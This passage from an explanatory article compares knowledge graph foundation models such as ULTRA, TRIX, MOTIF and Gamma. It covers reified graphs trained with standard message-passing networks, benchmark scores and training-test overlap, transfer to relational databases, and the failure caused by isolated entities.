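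Removing the distinction between the four kinds of edge lowered the model's average zero-shot MRR on the 54 graphs from 0.366 to 0.316. Also using a network that gives each relation a single vector for all queries lowered it to 0.199. The starting vector of ones on the query relation is therefore more important than the edge distinction.

Training on more graphs didn't help much. Performance levelled off after three, and early experiments with more parameters brought no significant improvement either.

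### Richer information about relations

Later models mostly keep ULTRA's two stages and try to recover the detail that the relation graph loses. According to the summary in *KGPFN*, TRIX also encodes which entities two relations share, and updates the entity and relation vectors together. This should separate "drives" from "linkedTo", because "drives" shares two proteins with "inhibits" while "linkedTo" shares only one.

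MOTIF, the model introduced in *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?*, uses patterns of more than two relations. Xu explains that pairs can mislead because a path in the relation graph may match no real chain of facts. Suppose some people in a graph were born in capitals, and some countries with a recorded capital are members of the EU. The relation graph then has an edge from bornIn to capitalOf and another from capitalOf to memberOf, even if no chain of facts leads from a person through a capital to the EU. ULTRA's third step follows real chains, but the relation vectors it uses come from a graph that may contain such false paths.

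*Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* presents a model that uses different edges for paths that return to their starting point, such as Paris to France by capitalOf and back by hasCapital, and paths that lead elsewhere. ULTRA's relation graph does not distinguish between the two.

Gamma, introduced by Xin, Nayyeri and colleagues (2025) in *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model*, changes the messages instead. ULTRA combines vectors only by multiplying them position by position, as DistMult does. Gamma runs several kinds of multiplication in parallel, including the one from ComplEx, and learns how much weight to give each. Xin and colleagues report an average MRR 4.4 percent higher than ULTRA's. Flock replaces message passing with random walks through the graph, which it processes as sequences.

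Other models take examples from the new graph at query time. KG-ICL uses a few small subgraphs around known facts with the query relation. KGPFN takes 20 true facts with the query relation and 80 false ones, and a Transformer compares each candidate with them. These examples can indicate how far to trust a pattern in that graph. In an illustration from the KGPFN paper, being born in London correctly suggests that the AI researcher Demis Hassabis is British, but being born in Beijing is a less reliable guide to the nationality of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who works at Stanford.

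The examples add time to each query. On FB15k-237, KGPFN takes about 62 milliseconds per query and Flock takes 491, while ULTRA, TRIX and MOTIF each take under 19.

SEMMA adds vectors that a language model computes from the relations' names. It could distinguish "drives" from "linkedTo" by name alone, and it would have some information even about a relation without facts. Any weaknesses in the names also carry over to the vectors.

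Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling*, change how the models are trained but not the models themselves. The usual corrupted triples, such as (Obama, born_in, Basketball), are too easy for a trained model to reject. Their method gradually mixes in harder ones, such as (Obama, born_in, Chicago), using entities that occur with similar relations. They report that this improves ULTRA, MOTIF and SEMMA, among others.

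### Making every fact a node

All of these models need an architecture designed for the purpose. In *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, Pradel (September 2026) asked whether an ordinary message-passing network could do the same if the graph were written differently.

Reification here means turning each fact into a node. The new graph has three kinds of node, for entities, facts and relations. Each fact node links to its head, its tail and its relation, and each of these links back, so there are six kinds of link whatever the original graph is about. The drug graph becomes 16 nodes (six entities, six facts and four relations) and 36 links. "Inhibits" becomes a node without a name, and the network can detect that two facts have this same relation because both link to that node.

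To answer (vemurafenib, treats, ?), the program adds one trained vector to the node for vemurafenib and another to the node for "treats". Message passing then spreads this information. One route starts at the node for "treats" and runs as follows:

1. the fact that imatinib treats leukaemia
2. leukaemia
3. the fact that BCR-ABL drives leukaemia
4. the node for "drives"
5. the fact that BRAF drives melanoma
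6. melanoma

The network therefore doesn't need a separate relation graph to detect that "drives" and "treats" end at the same kind of entity. Each link in the original graph becomes two, so Pradel used twelve rounds to cover the same distance as ULTRA's six. The new graph also has many more nodes, with FB15k-237 growing from 14,541 to about 287,000.

Pradel trained five standard, unmodified networks on a single Freebase graph of 4,245 triples. Each trained for at most 30 minutes on one GPU. ULTRA's training graphs have about 130 times as many triples.

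### Forty benchmarks

The table shows the average zero-shot MRR on 40 benchmarks. The best of the five networks was a graph attention network, and the weakest was R-GCN, an older design. ULTRA appears twice because Pradel copied its published scores and also reran the released model with the evaluation code used for the other networks.

| Model | 12 with new entities | 13 with new entities and relations | 15 others | All 40 |
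|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network, reified graph | 0.546 | 0.332 | 0.226 | 0.356 |
| R-GCN, reified graph | 0.434 | 0.207 | 0.107 | 0.238 |
| ULTRA, run again | 0.522 | 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.373 |
| ULTRA, published scores | 0.549 | 0.352 | 0.273 | 0.382 |

In the controlled comparison, the attention network scores 0.017 lower than ULTRA overall, although it trained on one small graph. Most of ULTRA's lead comes from Wikidata benchmarks and one unusual graph, FBNELL. The result suggests that ULTRA transfers in large part because it does not use names or trained relation vectors, and that its particular architecture matters less.

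GraphSAGE, one of the five networks, ignores the labels on the links, so it can distinguish a fact's head from its tail only through the rest of the structure. It still had an MRR of 0.293, 82 percent of the attention network's. As with PageRank, much of what scores well on the benchmarks evidently has little to do with what a relation means.

ULTRA was trained on graphs from Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata, and most of the 40 benchmarks come from the same three sources. Pradel therefore also compared the models on 13 benchmarks from sources that neither model was trained on. The attention network scored 0.361 and ULTRA 0.362, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs.

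Pradel describes three of the 13 datasets in this subset as derived from Hetionet, a biomedical graph, but they are the ones that Hamaguchi and colleagues made from WordNet11 in 2017, and ULTRA had trained on another WordNet graph. The other ten are nine NELL benchmarks and one called Metafam. On those ten, Pradel's figures average 0.454 for the attention network and 0.451 for ULTRA, so the conclusion still holds.

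Both models do very badly on the three Hamaguchi datasets, with average MRRs of 0.05 and 0.07. Earlier tests on these datasets were much easier because they ranked the correct entity against 50 random candidates instead of all entities. On the first dataset, ULTRA's Hits@10 is 79.6 percent against 50 random candidates and 9.2 percent against all entities.

### Which model is best?

Pradel also collected the zero-shot scores that the developers of four newer models had published for 25 of the benchmarks, and averaged them:

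| Model | MRR on 25 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| TRIX | 0.462 |
| Flock | 0.457 |
| Gamma | 0.451 |
| ULTRA, published scores | 0.446 |
| MOTIF | 0.441 |
| Attention network, reified graph | 0.434 |
| ULTRA, run again | 0.430 |

TRIX scores highest, but its lead over ULTRA's published scores (0.015) is slightly smaller than the gap between ULTRA's published and rerun scores (0.017). That gap arises because the published figures come from the original software, while the downloadable model is a later version written with a different library. The later version's documentation lists lower scores for some benchmarks. On the fourth WordNet pair, MRR fell from 0.611 as published to 0.484 in the rerun. Xin and colleagues also reran ULTRA and got an average of 0.518 on the first 12 benchmarks, close to Pradel's 0.522 and well below the published 0.549.

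Small errors in the evaluation can matter too. In the first version of Pradel's study, eight of the test graphs included some reversed links as extra facts. Correcting this barely changed the attention network's average but moved one of another network's scores by 0.081. Nobody has run all the newer models on one machine with one program, so the order of the first five rows is not settled.

Another comparison ranks a different model first. On 57 graphs without fine-tuning, *KGPFN* reports an average MRR of 0.396 for its own model, 0.392 for Flock, 0.391 for TRIX, 0.372 for MOTIF and 0.366 for ULTRA. The 57 include the three training graphs, but the ULTRA figure is the one Galkin and colleagues published for the other 54. The top three models are within 0.005 of each other, which is too small a difference to mean much under these conditions. The best newer models probably do improve on ULTRA,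 since they score higher in both comparisons, but the gain is modest.

### Test graphs cut from the training graphs

Xu raised a more basic objection in October 2026. Most inductive benchmarks are pieces of FB15k-237, WN18RR and a few other graphs, but foundation models were trained on the whole of FB15k-237 and WN18RR. Entities that are new within a benchmark are therefore not new to these models.

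Xu measured this for GraphOracle, another foundation model that builds a relation graph. These are the shares of entities and relations in the test data that also occur in its training data:

| Benchmark | Entities (percent) | Relations (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, pair 1 | 100.0 | not reported |
| WN18RR, pair 1 | 83.9 | not reported |
| FB-25 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| FB-100 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

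FB-100 is meant to be one of the hardest benchmarks because its training and test graphs have no relations in common. But a model trained on all of FB15k-237 has already processed every relation in the test graph. ULTRA was trained on the same two graphs, so its training data should overlap with the test graph to a similar degree.

It is less clear how much this inflates the scores. A language model can recall a fact about Messi from its training text, but ULTRA has no vector for Messi or any relation, and its 177,000 parameters leave little room to memorise individual facts from hundreds of thousands. It could still learn how Freebase is organised, such as which shapes of relation graph occur in it. That would help on every piece of Freebase but not on a company's database. Xu's figures also cover only entities and relations, so they don't show how many test facts were in the training data.

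Three results suggest that overlap is not the main explanation. One is that ULTRA also did better than the specialists on NELL, which it was not trained on. Its average MRR on the four NELL pairs was 0.576, compared with 0.464 for the best models trained on them.

Xu's own model, QORH, is not a foundation model and trains only on the training graph of each benchmark, which avoids the overlap. It builds relation vectors from whole path rules, and its MRRs are about the same as ULTRA's published zero-shot scores on the three benchmarks where all relations are new:

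| Benchmark | QORH, no overlap | ULTRA, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FB-100 | 0.456 | 0.449 |
| NL-100 (from NELL) | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| WK-100 (from Wikidata) | 0.181 | 0.164 |

Scores at this level are evidently possible without any overlap, for relations that are completely new.

The third result is from Pradel, who retrained the attention network on CoDEx-Small, a Wikidata graph, to see whether this would help on the Wikidata benchmarks. The retrained network scored 0.003 lower on them than the network trained on Freebase, and 0.059 lower over all 40 benchmarks. If models benefited mainly from familiarity with a source, its scores on the Wikidata benchmarks should have risen.

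### A different kind of data

Benchmarks from NELL are new to ULTRA, but NELL is a collection of general facts much like Freebase. Pradel also tried a different kind of data, using two relational databases whose tables refer to each other. A column in a table of race results, for instance, may point to rows in a table of drivers. Such a database becomes a graph if each row is an entity, each column that points to rows is a relation, and each cell that points to a row is a fact. The task was to predict which row a cell points to, without using any names or values.

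Transfer was much less reliable here. The networks trained on 4,245 Freebase triples had a Hits@10 of zero on the driver and car maker columns of a Formula 1 database. Training on three knowledge graphs improved results greatly, and a reified model trained this way reached a Hits@10 between 0.78 and 1.00 on four of these columns.

ULTRA, trained on the same three graphs, beat a simple rule based on the number of links per row on only one of the 13 columns in this database. On the other database, which holds posts, votes and comments, it beat the rule on none of the 11 columns. A version of ULTRA trained on more graphs beat both the rule and an untrained network on five columns in each database. One trained model can therefore be applied to any graph, but its performance still depends on its training data, and good benchmark averages don't guarantee useful predictions on unfamiliar kinds of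 data.

### Five entities without facts

The benchmark FBNELL, which combines Freebase and NELL, shows a limit that training cannot remove. Its inference graph contains five isolated entities (entities that occur in none of the given facts), and each occurs in exactly one test triple.

Pradel's networks did not get an excellent score on any of the 1,194 queries. An isolated entity receives no messages, so it keeps its starting vector through all twelve rounds. Since the networks don't use names, all five isolated entities have the same vector. No entity in the training graph was isolated, so training never adjusted the score for this vector, and that score happened to be higher than any connected entity's. The five isolated entities therefore took the first five places in every query's ranking.

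A correct answer that would have ranked first now ranked sixth, and contributed 0.17 to the MRR instead of 1. In each of the attention network's three training runs, between 454 and 470 correct answers ranked sixth. The network's MRR was 0.106, about 0.38 lower than it would have been without the five candidates ranked above them, and its Hits@1 was zero.

ULTRA was unaffected, with an MRR of 0.473. Pradel explains that on any graph, some candidates are too far from the query's entity for its messages to reach them. A version of ULTRA that gave unreached candidates high scores would fail on every graph, so training had already lowered those scores. Six reified models whose final scoring step also takes the query into account avoided the problem and scored between 0.31 and 0.43. Their training also differed from that of the other models, so the scoring step may not be the only reason. The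 attention network trained on CoDEx-Small also avoided the problem, with an MRR of 0.357, apparently by luck.

These repairs stop the isolated entities from spoiling other queries, but they don't help with the five queries whose correct answer is an isolated entity. ULTRA gives all five the same score, and the correct one ranked between 12th and 530th. Any model that works only from the facts has to treat isolated entities alike.

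The same is true when the isolated entity is in the question. If someone adds five new people to a graph by name only and asks for their nationalities, ULTRA has to give all five the same ranking of countries.
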